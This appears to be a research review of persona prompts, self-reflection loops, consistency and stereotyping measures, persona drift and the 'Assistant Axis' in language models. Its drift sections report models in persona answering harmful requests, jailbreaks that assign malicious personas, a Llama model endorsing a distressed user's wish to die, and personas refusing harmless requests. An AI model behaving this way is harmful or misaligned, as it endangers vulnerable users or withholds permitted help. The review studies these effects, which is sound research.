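# Persona prompts and self-reflection in language-model agents: consistent or stereotyped behaviour?

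## Persona prompts, reflection steps and what counts as consistent or stereotyped

A persona prompt tells a language model who to be. It may name a profession, a demographic identity, a character or a set of traits. In a reflection step, a model reviews its own earlier output and keeps or revises it. Developers use both techniques in chatbots, in automated software work and in simulations of survey respondents, and neither requires retraining the model. It is less clear whether a persona prompt makes a model behave the same way across occasions, whether the resulting behaviour caricatures the group in the prompt, and whether a reflection step changes either. Answering these questions requires distinguishing some properties that people often conflate in everyday speech.

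### How a prompt sets a character

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. To produce a reply, the surrounding software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how this process produces a character. If the sequence opens with a description of a speaker, followed by the start of a conversation, the most likely continuation, based on the human writing in the model's training data, is a line that suits the description. Commercial developers put such descriptions in a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation and that users normally do not see.

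Shanahan and colleagues argue that a persona prompt narrows the range of possible characters without selecting one. They compare this to the game of 20 questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a model told to think of an object only generates each yes or no to fit its earlier answers. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. Two runs of the same persona prompt can therefore produce different characters.

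Their argument concerned base models, which have learned only to predict text. Commercial models go through a second phase, post-training, in which developers reinforce helpful, accurate replies and discourage harmful ones. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that post-training refines one character, the "Assistant", out of the many that a base model can simulate. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, anyone who writes a persona prompt is requesting one character from a model that post-training has already shaped towards another.

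Persona prompts can specify expertise, a demographic identity, a character or personal traits. An expert prompt names a speciality, as in "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python", an example from *Prompting best practices*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Prompts that name a profession or social role are also called role prompts. A demographic prompt can be as short as "You are a Hispanic woman", which Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) give as the direct form in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*. Other researchers signal the same identity through a surname or a mock interview. A character prompt can describe a fictional company chatbot, as in Anthropic's example "You are AcmeBot, the enterprise-grade AI assistant for AcmeTechCo." A trait prompt describes dispositions. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*,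 Bang, Kim and Min (2026) tell some of their simulated voters "You rarely follow politics. You form opinions issue by issue". All four types give the persona to the model. In *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from personalisation, where the persona describes the user and the model adapts its replies to that person.

Many experiments on persona prompts involve agents. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use, repeatedly planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. In its business-trip example, the agent transcribes the receipts, sorts the expenses and submits them. When the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask permission to look up the company's policy before trying again. Research on personas uses the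 word more loosely, for any language model that takes actions over several steps, such as by using tools, playing a game or answering as a simulated person.

People write persona prompts for several reasons. The simplest is to set a model's tone, and Anthropic currently advises that a role focuses both tone and behaviour. In an earlier guide, Anthropic also promised better accuracy in legal analysis and financial modelling, and gave the example of a model reviewing a contract as a general counsel. Survey researchers and product teams want simulated respondents because, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) note in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a real survey can take months and cost thousands of dollars, whereas a simulated one takes minutes. Designers of multi-agent systems use roles to divide labour. Tseng and colleagues describe simulated software companies with executives, engineers and testers,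 as well as panels of medical specialists. The case for reflection came from the way people revise their writing. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who types "Send me the data ASAP", rereads it, realises it sounds rude and rewrites it more politely. The analogy holds for a model only if it can criticise a draft well more easily than it can write a good first draft.

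### Reflection as a procedure

Madaan and colleagues turned the drafting analogy into a loop with one model and three prompts.

1. The model receives the task and returns a first draft.
2. The same model receives the task and the draft, with a request for feedback. Worked examples in the prompt steer it towards criticism that points at particular phrases and proposes a concrete change.
3. If the loop has reached its limit, or the feedback contains a stopping signal such as a high enough score, the latest draft becomes the output.
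4. Otherwise the same model receives the task together with all earlier drafts and criticisms, returns a new draft, and the loop goes back to step 2.

In Madaan and colleagues' experiments, the loop ran at most four times. One illustration starts with a short program that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time. The feedback describes this as brute force and suggests the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which the next draft uses. Nobody runs the program during the loop, and the model receives no external feedback, meaning information about an answer's quality from outside the model. The only outside help is the worked examples in the prompts, which the researchers wrote before the task began.

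*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for agents that works across whole attempts at a task. An evaluator scores each attempt, and a language model uses the score and the record of the attempt to write a short lesson about which action went wrong and what to do instead. The software stores the lesson in a memory, usually limited to between one and three entries, and includes that memory in the prompt for the next attempt. The cycle repeats until the evaluator passes the result or the attempts run out. The network's weights do not change, so everything the agent learns is in the stored text.

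Whether the scoring step in this procedure uses external feedback depends on the evaluator. For questions about Wikipedia articles, Shinn and colleagues compared each answer with the reference answer and told the agent whether it was right. A person with a real question has no reference answer. In a simulated household, where the environment signals only that a task is complete, one version of the agent followed a hand-written rule to reflect if the same action had brought the same response more than three times or if the attempt had passed 30 actions. Another version had a language model classify the attempt, which adds no outside evidence. For programming tasks, the model writes its own unit tests (small programs that check another program), and an interpreter runs them. The results come from outside the model, but the tests depend on the model's understanding of the task, so a misunderstanding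 can cause errors in both the program and the tests.

A second model does not by itself supply external feedback either. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes a loop in which one model call generates a response and another evaluates it. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, distinguish evaluators that read only the agent's transcript from evaluators that can inspect the outside world. If an agent writes that a website's traffic has improved, an evaluator that reads only the transcript can judge how plausible the claim is, while one with access to the traffic data can check it. In experiments on reflection, "the model corrected itself" may describe a model that received a test result or one that received only its own words, and the measured gains and losses from a second pass depend heavily on which it was.

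### Consistency, fidelity and stereotyping

Consistency is how far a model with the same persona behaves the same way across repeats, tasks and turns of a conversation. The simplest test is to ask the same simulated person the same question twice. Bang and colleagues measure reliability as the share of variation in the answers that comes from stable differences between simulated people, rather than from fluctuation in each one's answers. They then divide it by the same figure for real respondents. In one of their surveys, most of these respondents answered the same questions again ten days later. Real people sometimes answer differently the second time, so a simulation that never does is also unlike them.

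Fidelity is how closely the behaviour matches the assigned persona. For a survey respondent, a researcher can compare the model's answer with that of the person whose details went into the prompt, or compare the spread of the model's answers for a group with the group's real spread. These individual and aggregate comparisons can disagree, so Chen and colleagues report them separately. Fidelity is harder to determine for an expert or a fictional character, because no survey supplies the right answer.

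Stereotyping has two parts, exaggerating the differences between groups and erasing the differences among members of one group. Differences can also disappear across groups when many differently described people are given only a few kinds of response, which is called persona collapse. Exaggeration and within-group erasure both affect R-squared, a common measure of the share of variation in answers that group membership explains. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) computes R-squared for people, to establish the most a persona could tell a model about their answers. Chen and colleagues compute it for both people and the model and compare the results. The human figure is the baseline because groups do differ, and a model that erased every difference between them would also be wrong.

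A small example shows how the measures can differ. Ten people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5. The five in group A answer 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and the five in group B answer 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4. The overall average is 3, and the squared distances of the ten answers from it add up to 12. The group averages are 3.4 and 2.6. If everyone had given their own group's average, the squared distances would add up to only 1.6. R-squared is 1.6 divided by 12, or 0.13, so a respondent's group predicts their answer only weakly.

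Suppose a model simulates the same ten people and answers 4 for every member of A and 2 for every member of B, however often the researcher repeats the question. All the variation lies between the groups, so R-squared is 1. The model is both perfectly consistent and wholly stereotyped, so repeating the question can't reveal the stereotyping. The table compares this model with two other imaginary simulators. One always returns each person's real answer, and the other draws a fresh answer at random from the five real answers in the person's group. The figures for the random simulator are long-run averages.

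| Simulator | Reliability on repeats | R-squared | Exact matches out of 10 | Distance from the group's real spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for every A, 2 for every B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 point |
| Each person's real answer, every time | 1 | 0.13 | 10 | 0 |
| Fresh random draw from the group | 0.13 | 0.13 | 2.8 | 0 |

The last column gives the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of scale points by which the simulated answers would have to shift to reproduce the real spread. The random simulator is perfect by this measure, and its R-squared is exactly right. But it doesn't simulate any particular person, because each "person" may hold a different opinion a minute later. A lookup table that returned the most common answer in each group, which is 3 for both, would match four of the ten people, more than the random simulator does. Chen and colleagues use this kind of lookup table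 as a minimum standard for individual predictions.

R-squared can be high even when a model gets the gap between groups roughly right. If a model answered 4 for every A and 3 for every B, the gap would be one point, close to the real 0.8, but R-squared would be 1 because answers would not vary within either group. Bang and colleagues therefore report the gap between political parties and the spread within each party alongside the combined figure. Stable differences between groups are part of the stable differences between people, so in a large sample R-squared cannot exceed reliability. Making the answers more random lowers both, so a lower R-squared is an improvement only if reliability does not fall too.

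Free text needs different measures. Lutz and colleagues have models write self-descriptions, then count the words that appear significantly more often for one group than for a reference group. They also measure how much the texts within a group differ in meaning. They treat a strong difference between groups as a warning sign, reasoning that people's real self-descriptions seldom differ by race and gender alone. In surveys, they expect groups to differ and measure how far the models' answers are from real opinions. The same difference between two personas can therefore count as stereotyping in self-descriptions but as accuracy in a survey.

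Alignment artifacts can distort all three measurements. These are behaviours of a simulated persona that come from the model's training to be helpful, harmless and agreeable, not from the persona. For example, a model prompted to play a quarrelsome landlord might reply courteously every time. A repeat test would score this landlord as fully consistent, although the courtesy comes from the model's training. Some lapses are obvious. Lutz and colleagues removed replies in which the model had dropped the persona and answered as an AI assistant. Courtesy is harder to filter out, because some landlords are polite. The usual check is a no-persona baseline, which runs the same model on the same task without the persona prompt. If the behaviour is the same, the persona prompt did not produce it.

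## Repeat tests: the same persona asked again and in other tasks

In a repeat test, the researcher keeps the persona prompt fixed and either asks the same question in a fresh conversation, so that only the random draw of tokens differs, or sets a different task. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) did both in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* They also checked whether specifying one attribute in the prompt fixes others that the prompt doesn't mention.

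### Runs and tasks

The experiment used five open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and 44 personas. One persona was happy and one was sad. Four combined left or right economic views with libertarian or authoritarian social views, and six had an occupation: pilot, economist, actor, nurse, CEO or sales assistant. The other 32 covered every combination of high and low on the Big Five, the personality traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Each persona answered questionnaires, wrote essays and social media posts, and replied to open questions, including one about music. In a longer version of the open questions, a second model responded and the persona replied again. The researchers ran everything five times.

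A scoring key turned the questionnaire answers into labels such as "happy" or "introverted". For free text, the model GPT-4o chose the label and rated its own confidence. Its labels agreed reasonably well with human ones on 100 examples (Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.68). The consistency measure was the normalised entropy of the labels,

*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) / log *k*,

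where *p*(*x*) is the share of responses with label *x* and *k* is the number of possible labels. *H* is 0 if every response has the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly spread. Nine "happy" responses and one "sad" one give 0.47. When GPT-4o was unsure of a label, the researchers counted the response as a random pick, which raises the entropy. A high value can therefore mean that the persona contradicted itself or that it showed nothing either way.

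The table gives the entropies for Llama-3.3 70B, the largest of the five models. Lower values are steadier.

| Attribute scored | Happiness personas | Occupation personas | Personality personas | Political personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Occupation | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Personality | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Politics | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

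When the attribute scored was the one in the prompt, happiness was the most consistent and politics the least. The same was true of Qwen-2.5 32B and Ministral-8B. Social media posts, questionnaires and essays gave the most consistent results, and single replies to open questions the least. Adding a second reply helped slightly, because there was more text in which the persona could show. But in both conversational tasks, the attributes named in the prompt were not significantly more consistent than those it left out. Much of this is because the attributes often don't come up, since a question about music gives a simulated libertarian little reason to mention politics. Even so, a persona that looks consistent in a questionnaire may be barely detectable in a chat.

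Among the personality personas, models expressed antagonistic and unconscientious characters less clearly than agreeable and conscientious ones. Kao and Volkova, in *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, traced this to particular questions. They told six small models that they had a high or low level of one trait, then gave them a 50-item personality questionnaire, 100 times for each trait and level. On a scale from 1 to 5, the "high" prompts produced average trait scores between 3.86 and 5.00, while the "low" prompts produced averages between 1.00 and 3.83. The answers that didn't fit the "low" prompts were repeatedly on the same items. Gemma 2, told that it had low agreeableness, scored 1.33 on the trait as a whole but never agreed with the item "Insult people". Claude 3 Haiku did not agree with it in 99 of 100 runs. Both results look like effects of alignment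 training.

### Attributes the prompt never mentioned

The table's occupation column shows that, oddly, naming only a job gave steadier personality labels (0.16) than specifying all five personality traits (0.27). Qwen and Ministral showed the same pattern. Reusens and colleagues attribute such spillover to two causes, one of which is a default persona. Unless the prompt directs them otherwise, the models write as someone happy, agreeable, conscientious and open. A job title leaves this default in place, whereas many of the personality prompts contradict it.

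The other cause is stereotype. In Qwen, whose results the researchers treat as representative, every occupation came out extraverted except the economist, who was more introverted. The sad character was more introverted, less conscientious and less open than the happy one, and its texts more often suggested an artistic job. Right-wing and authoritarian characters were less agreeable than their opposites. So assigning "economist" also makes the character more introverted, at least in this model, but leaves its politics close to random (0.74 in the table). With one economist among six occupations, the experiment can't show how general the pattern is. Low entropy on an unassigned trait is also ambiguous, because the nurse's extraversion could come from a stereotype of nurses or from the model's default behaviour. Only a no-persona baseline could separate the two.

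### What a persona reports and what observers see

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) included such a baseline. The researchers prompted seven models to play a person with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), using three wordings of each prompt, and ran each combination 50 times. In every run, the model described a typical workday in the first person, then filled in a 12-item ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three other model calls, without access to the persona prompt, read the description and completed the observer's version of the questionnaire. As a check, five psychologists rated 20 of the descriptions, and their average ratings agreed closely with the model observers'.

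The table gives the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Persona | Self-report | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 (4.5) | 2.2 (1.8) |
| Low ADHD | 1.2 (1.5) | 0.4 (1.9) |
| Moderate ADHD | 18.5 (4.0) | 15.6 (3.8) |
| High ADHD | 29.0 (2.6) | 20.0 (2.7) |

Both measures were steady. The assigned persona accounted for 92% of the variation in self-reports and 90% in observers' ratings, with about 7% unexplained in each. These shares are partly a result of the design, because personas placed at the bottom, middle and top of a scale will differ greatly in any case.

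Self-reports and observer ratings also differed, with high-ADHD personas rating their symptoms nine points higher than observers did. One reason is that the model fills in the questionnaire with the persona prompt in view and can convert the description directly into answers, while an observer has only the story. Another is that the questionnaire covers every symptom, while an account of a workday includes only those that happen to come up. The row without a persona suggests that part of a self-report score also reflects how models fill in questionnaires. Models with no instruction about ADHD still reported a moderate level of it, though their workday accounts showed almost none. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that adults with ADHD and the people who know them also agree only moderately, so a gap is not in itself unrealistic. But the gap in their study widened during long conversations,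 as the observers' ratings fell and the self-reports stayed steady.

Self-reports can be circular, too. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models wrote personas from questionnaire scores, and the personas were then given the same questionnaire. The new scores matched the old ones well, but the written descriptions closely echoed some of the questionnaire's items, so a model can pass this test by repeating what the description says.

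### Questionnaire traits and behaviour in tasks

A workday story is still a persona's description of itself, so a harder test compares its questionnaire answers with its choices in a separate task. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reported that models' stable self-reported traits did not consistently predict such choices. A fair objection is that the Big Five also predict specific actions poorly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20.

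*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) took up this objection by testing 11 models on risk-taking in a card game, giving way to social pressure, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. Alongside the Big Five, it used questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which ask about attitudes and intentions towards one specific act, such as turning over cards carefully in this game. Big Five scores failed to predict behaviour even when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three showed a significant correlation, and only one of those was in the expected direction. Answers to the specific questions predicted behaviour much better, with an average correlation of 0.40 over the first three tasks, which is within the range for people.

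Some of that success came from the model rereading its own answers. When the researchers moved the questionnaire to a separate conversation, the correlation for social pressure fell from 0.47 to −0.07. For honesty it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, so the correlation can persist across conversations when the behaviour is stable.

Kocielnik and colleagues then used 30 character descriptions to try to restore the lost links between self-reports and behaviour. With these descriptions, self-reports from the two kinds of session agreed better in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But the correlation between self-reports and behaviour rose only to 0.09 for social pressure and dropped to 0.38 for honesty, and none of the nine models whose overall link had failed in separate conversations recovered it. A persona prompt can thus make a model's self-description more distinct and repeatable without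 a matching change in its behaviour.

Two studies of models without personas suggest that the gap between self-report and behaviour also occurs outside role-play. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about habits that language models actually have, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and asked each question 30 times. The trait scores were almost identical from run to run, but their correlation with human ratings of the same models' replies averaged only 0.09. Talkativeness, at 0.40, was a partial exception. The human ratings correlated 0.51 with those of a separate panel of models, so poor human rating is not the obvious explanation for the gap. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, examined recorded agent runs from 80 models on tasks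 such as programming and research. Models had stable working styles across tasks, but self-reported extraversion correlated only 0.07 with how energetically a model wrote while working. In people, the correlation between traits and matching behaviour is around 0.30.

### Agents and people under linked questions

Judging stability also requires a comparison with people. An early attempt, *Stick to your Role!* (2024), measured simulated characters' personal values after conversations on different topics and found every model less stable than people. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) examined facts instead of values, giving the same interview to 63 people and eight groups of ten persona agents.

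The interview opens with ten questions about topics such as birth year, work and children. Forty follow-ups then build on earlier answers. For example, someone who claims to have taught a course last term may be asked for the course code, and the software then looks the course up online and asks whether it has found the right one. The interview ends by repeating the ten opening questions. Linked questions can expose contradictions that no pair of answers reveals. One agent gave the name of its spouse as it appears on the marriage certificate, later said that this person had died in 2004, and then dated the marriage to 2018.

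Each of the three scores runs from 0 to 1:

- Internal consistency combines the share of turns with a substantive answer and the share of later answers that contradict nothing said before.
- External consistency combines the share of turns that contain a checkable claim and the share of confirmed claims that web evidence does not refute.
- Retest consistency is the share of opening questions that get the same answer at the end.

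The first two scores are harmonic means, which stay low if either part is low. The last column of the table comes from another test, in which the researchers asked the agents the opening questions again in a new conversation.

| Group | Internal | External | Retest | New conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 | not tested |
| Nemotron | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
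| Character.ai | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| DeepPersona | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Descriptive personas | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

No group of agents matched people on internal consistency, mostly because the agents evaded questions. Nemotron, DeepPersona, Twin 2K 500 and the descriptive personas contradicted themselves slightly less often than people did, but they gave a substantive answer in only 38% to 71% of turns, against 86% for people. Consistent LLM, a model trained specifically to stay in character, also contradicted itself less often than people but gave a substantive answer in only 20% of turns. Kim and colleagues count evasion against consistency, reasoning that an agent that dodges questions leaves nothing to check. That choice is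 defensible, but on contradictions alone, five of the eight groups would rank above people.

Character.ai's personas, which imitated public figures, scored higher than people on external consistency. They made checkable claims in more turns (66% against 51%), which outweighed their higher rate of false claims. People scored only 0.66 because much of an ordinary life isn't recorded online.

On the retest, two groups of agents scored higher than people, and Nemotron came within a point of the human score. People lost points when they replied that they had already answered. Character.ai, OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM changed basic facts, in one case a birth year from 1999 to 1944. All three did better in a new conversation than at the end of the old one, so the intervening questions had made them worse. Twin 2K 500 and the descriptive personas scored lower in a new conversation, which suggests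 that they had been relying on earlier answers they could still see in the old one. The human sample was small, mostly Korean and recruited through acquaintances, though the scores barely changed as it grew from 20 to 63 people.

### How a cliché or a sampling setting can raise the score

In all these designs, a model can score well by repeating a cliché, as in the two-group example. A real case appears in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models the details of five published patients and ran each condition 50 times. In 30% of the combinations of questionnaire item and condition, all 50 runs returned the same score. The scores were also wrong. The mildest patient had scored 2.64 on a severity scale from 0 to 6, but the models' averages for that patient ranged from 4.08 to 5.37. Healthy personas scored near the bottom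 of the scale, so the prompts did have an effect. But the models rated concern about weight and body shape at the maximum however ill the real patient had been.

The variation in these scores is a useful check on the 92% in *Stable Personas*. In this study, the models had to tell apart five patients who all had an eating disorder. The choice of patient explained 14% of the variation, while the choice of model explained 49%. Cutting the full case history down to a diagnosis, a few physical details and symptom frequency made almost no difference.

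A model's default manner can also be mistaken for a stable persona. *PTCBENCH* (2026) measured personality without a persona prompt and found very little variation over five trials, with low neuroticism in every system.

Sampling settings also affect how consistent the answers are. Temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. Near zero, it almost always picks the top token, which is called greedy decoding, so an identical prompt tends to produce an identical answer. In Shanahan and colleagues' game of 20 questions, a greedy model would reveal the same object every time the user regenerated the reply, although it had never settled on one. When Kim and colleagues switched to greedy decoding and shuffled the order of the questions, five groups of agents became slightly more consistent between conversations, but OpenCharacter fell from 0.59 to 0.40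 and Consistent LLM from 0.31 to 0.15. Instability therefore remained even without random sampling. Self-reports were steadier in Kocielnik and colleagues' persona condition, but some of the improvement may have come from the temperature, which was 0.2 in all of those runs and went up to 0.9 in the runs without personas.

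## Long conversations: how an assigned persona fades

Most repeat tests put the persona prompt just before the question, but a simulated patient or tutor has to keep its persona as more conversation separates the prompt from the latest message. Drift is the gradual loss of the assigned persona over such a conversation. Li and colleagues (2024, described in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, 2026) let LLaMA-2-70B converse with itself and found significant drift within eight rounds. This design can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the partner, whose persona may also be drifting. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, avoided this problem by fixing the user's messages in advance.

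### A hundred rounds in character

The experiment covered seven models from four families, ranging from 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the office manager Michael Scott and the spaceship computer HAL 9000. The system prompt described the character and told the model to stay in role even if someone asked whether it was an AI. Each model also went through the same dialogues without a persona.

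The experiment used two kinds of dialogue, each with 102 user messages. Persona-directed dialogues were interviews, with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" Goal-oriented dialogues used real requests to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon. Every model and character received the same messages, in two shuffled orders. Few real conversations with chatbots last this long. None of the dialogues came near the limit of what the models could read at once, so any fading did not happen because the persona prompt had been cut off.

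To test the models at different stages of a conversation, Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut each finished dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from no dialogue to the whole of it. They placed each opening portion between the persona prompt and every question in five test sets. For example, a model might read the description of Lestat, the first half of Lestat's interview and one question from a safety test. The next test question followed the same half-interview. Because only the preceding dialogue changed, the researchers could attribute changes in the scores to the dialogue.

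A judge model also rated the replies within the dialogues from 1 to 5 on knowledge of the character's background, style, and absence of out-of-character remarks. All three ratings fell. They were significantly below their starting level only in the final rounds of the interviews, but from round 7 in the goal-oriented dialogues, where they never recovered. The characters' Big Five traits, measured with open interview questions, moved away from the reference profiles and towards the traits of the model without a persona. Answers to questions about the character's life and expertise also got worse, to a similar degree after both kinds of dialogue.

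On general requests, models with a persona initially scored below the baseline, as they also do in short tasks, but caught up as the dialogues grew longer. Late in the goal-oriented dialogues, quality fell both with and without a persona, so the persona did not cause that part of the decline. On IFBench, a test in which a script checks exact constraints, such as including four different coordinating conjunctions, models with a persona were less accurate than the baseline in most rounds, and few of the changes over time were significant.

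The safety test, XSTest, mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound similar, such as "How do I kill a python script?" At the start, personas complied with more harmful requests than the baseline did and refused more harmless ones. As the dialogues went on, they refused more of the harmful requests and converged with the baseline, so drift made the models safer in this respect. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first answered a question about how to kill someone painfully but refused it after 102 rounds of interview.

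### Back to the default

There is good evidence that a model whose persona fades returns to its default behaviour rather than becoming incoherent. Luz de Araujo and colleagues searched for sets of words that distinguished replies with a persona from baseline replies without one. For example, "magnificent" marked Gemini's version of Gaston, the conceited hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, while "As an AI" marked the baseline. Over the dialogues, the persona's words became rarer and the baseline's became more common, and by the last round the number of distinguishing patterns had fallen by 41%. Incoherence would explain the loss of the persona's words but not the increase in the baseline's.

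Contrary to the pattern of fading, personas refused more and more harmless requests during the interviews, and their refusal rate stayed above the baseline. Some of these refusals were in character. For example, the model playing Juno MacGuff, a sarcastic teenager, declined to give Minnie Mouse's address, saying she was not a Disney character's personal assistant.

Goal-oriented talk probably makes the persona fade faster because it seldom renews it. An interview question prompts the model to write as Lestat, and the reply becomes part of the text the model continues. A request for a recipe prompts an ordinary recipe, and after thirty ordinary answers, another one is the most likely continuation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues similarly suggest that the growing dialogue dilutes the persona description. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes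 the same fading when a fixed numerical vector encodes the persona, and attributes it to recent tokens outweighing distant ones.

The goal-oriented dialogues may have received lower ratings overall simply because a topic like shortbread gives a model few chances to speak as a vampire. That would hardly explain the decline from round to round, because the order of the messages was shuffled. The difference between the two kinds of dialogue also remained when the researchers compared dialogues with the same number of tokens. Larger models lost less of the persona, though the loss was still significant in the largest ones.

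The experiment has three main limits. First, its characters are famous and probably appeared often in the models' training data, whereas an invented customer or patient exists only in the prompt. Second, the dialogues were artificial, with a user who never reacted when the model dropped its role. Third, most of the scores came from a judge model. One of the researchers rated 250 items, and the judge's overall agreement with those ratings was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65), but kappa was 0.96 for refusals, 0.44 for questions about the character and only 0.12 for general requests. Agreement on general requests was low partly because two answers were often equally good. Even so, the results on refusals are much more reliable than those on general requests. When rating the dialogues, the judge and the researcher gave the same score 64% of the time and were within one point 94% of the time.

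### The Assistant Axis

If models return to a default character, that character should leave some trace in their activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They located it by comparison with other characters:

1. They listed 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each.
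2. Under each prompt, the model answered 240 questions designed to bring out differences in character. This produced 1,200 answers per role.
3. A judge model marked each answer as fully, partly or not in the role, and the researchers discarded the answers that were not.
4. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers, usually at a middle layer, to get a vector for the role. Fully and partly role-played answers gave separate vectors.
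5. Principal component analysis then found the directions along which the role vectors differed most.

The first of these directions was almost the same in all three models. Ghosts, bards and other fantastical characters were at one end, and reviewers, evaluators and consultants at the other. The model's ordinary answers, without a role, lay close to the consultants' end, but nearer the middle on the other main directions. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as

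*v* = (average activation of the default Assistant) − (average of the fully role-played vectors).

This vector points in nearly the same direction as the first principal component. The projection of a reply's activations onto *v* measures how close the model is to its default character.

Steering, which adds a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model writes, showed that the axis affects behaviour and isn't only correlated with it. When Qwen was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the laboratory that developed it, but when steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, in this case by assigning a malicious persona.

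A second method, activation capping, intervenes only when the model strays too far:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0).

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection and *τ* is a floor. The formula raises a projection below *τ* to exactly *τ*; otherwise the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Capping activations at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four capability tests. It would not help a developer who wants an assigned persona to last, because it holds the model close to the Assistant. Steering away from the Assistant made models adopt roles more fully in single answers, but Lu and colleagues did not test whether it maintains a role over a long conversation.

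### How much the axis explains

One of their case studies closely matches the return to default behaviour. The first message told Qwen to play a broker who facilitates insider trading, and its activations started far from the Assistant. Questions about the broker's background moved them further away, while requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, brought them back. After enough explanations, the activations were within the Assistant's normal range. Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. The activations show the contrast between persona-directed and goal-oriented talk, but only in a single conversation.

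*Many Are My Names* (2026) suggests why a model returns so easily to its default character, the Assistant. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more interpretable features, to compare the Assistant with four role-played personas and with characters in a story. The personas kept a substantial core of the features associated with the Assistant, while the story characters did not. A model playing a role may therefore never fully leave its default character.

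The axis explains gradual drift less well. In conversations without an assigned persona, Lu and colleagues could predict the model's position on the axis fairly well from the user's latest message alone (R-squared between 0.53 and 0.77). The same message was a poor predictor of how far the model had moved since its previous reply (0.10). If assigned personas worked the same way, a question about Lestat's past should have restored the persona even after many questions about recipes. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that answers to such questions got worse as the dialogue grew. The latest message can explain why some topics suit a persona better than others, but the accumulated dialogue must also matter. A direct test would track the model's position on the axis through a hundred rounds with a persona prompt in place.

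### Departures from the default

Much of *The Assistant Axis* concerns movement in the opposite direction, away from the Assistant, which the paper also calls persona drift. In its experiments, each model had conversations of up to 15 turns, without a system prompt, with a stronger model playing the user. Coding and writing tasks kept the model near the Assistant. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved it away, especially when the user disclosed emotional distress or pressed the model to describe its inner experience. In one conversation, Llama eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to die, which it did not do with capping. The users were simulated, and none of the three models was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning.

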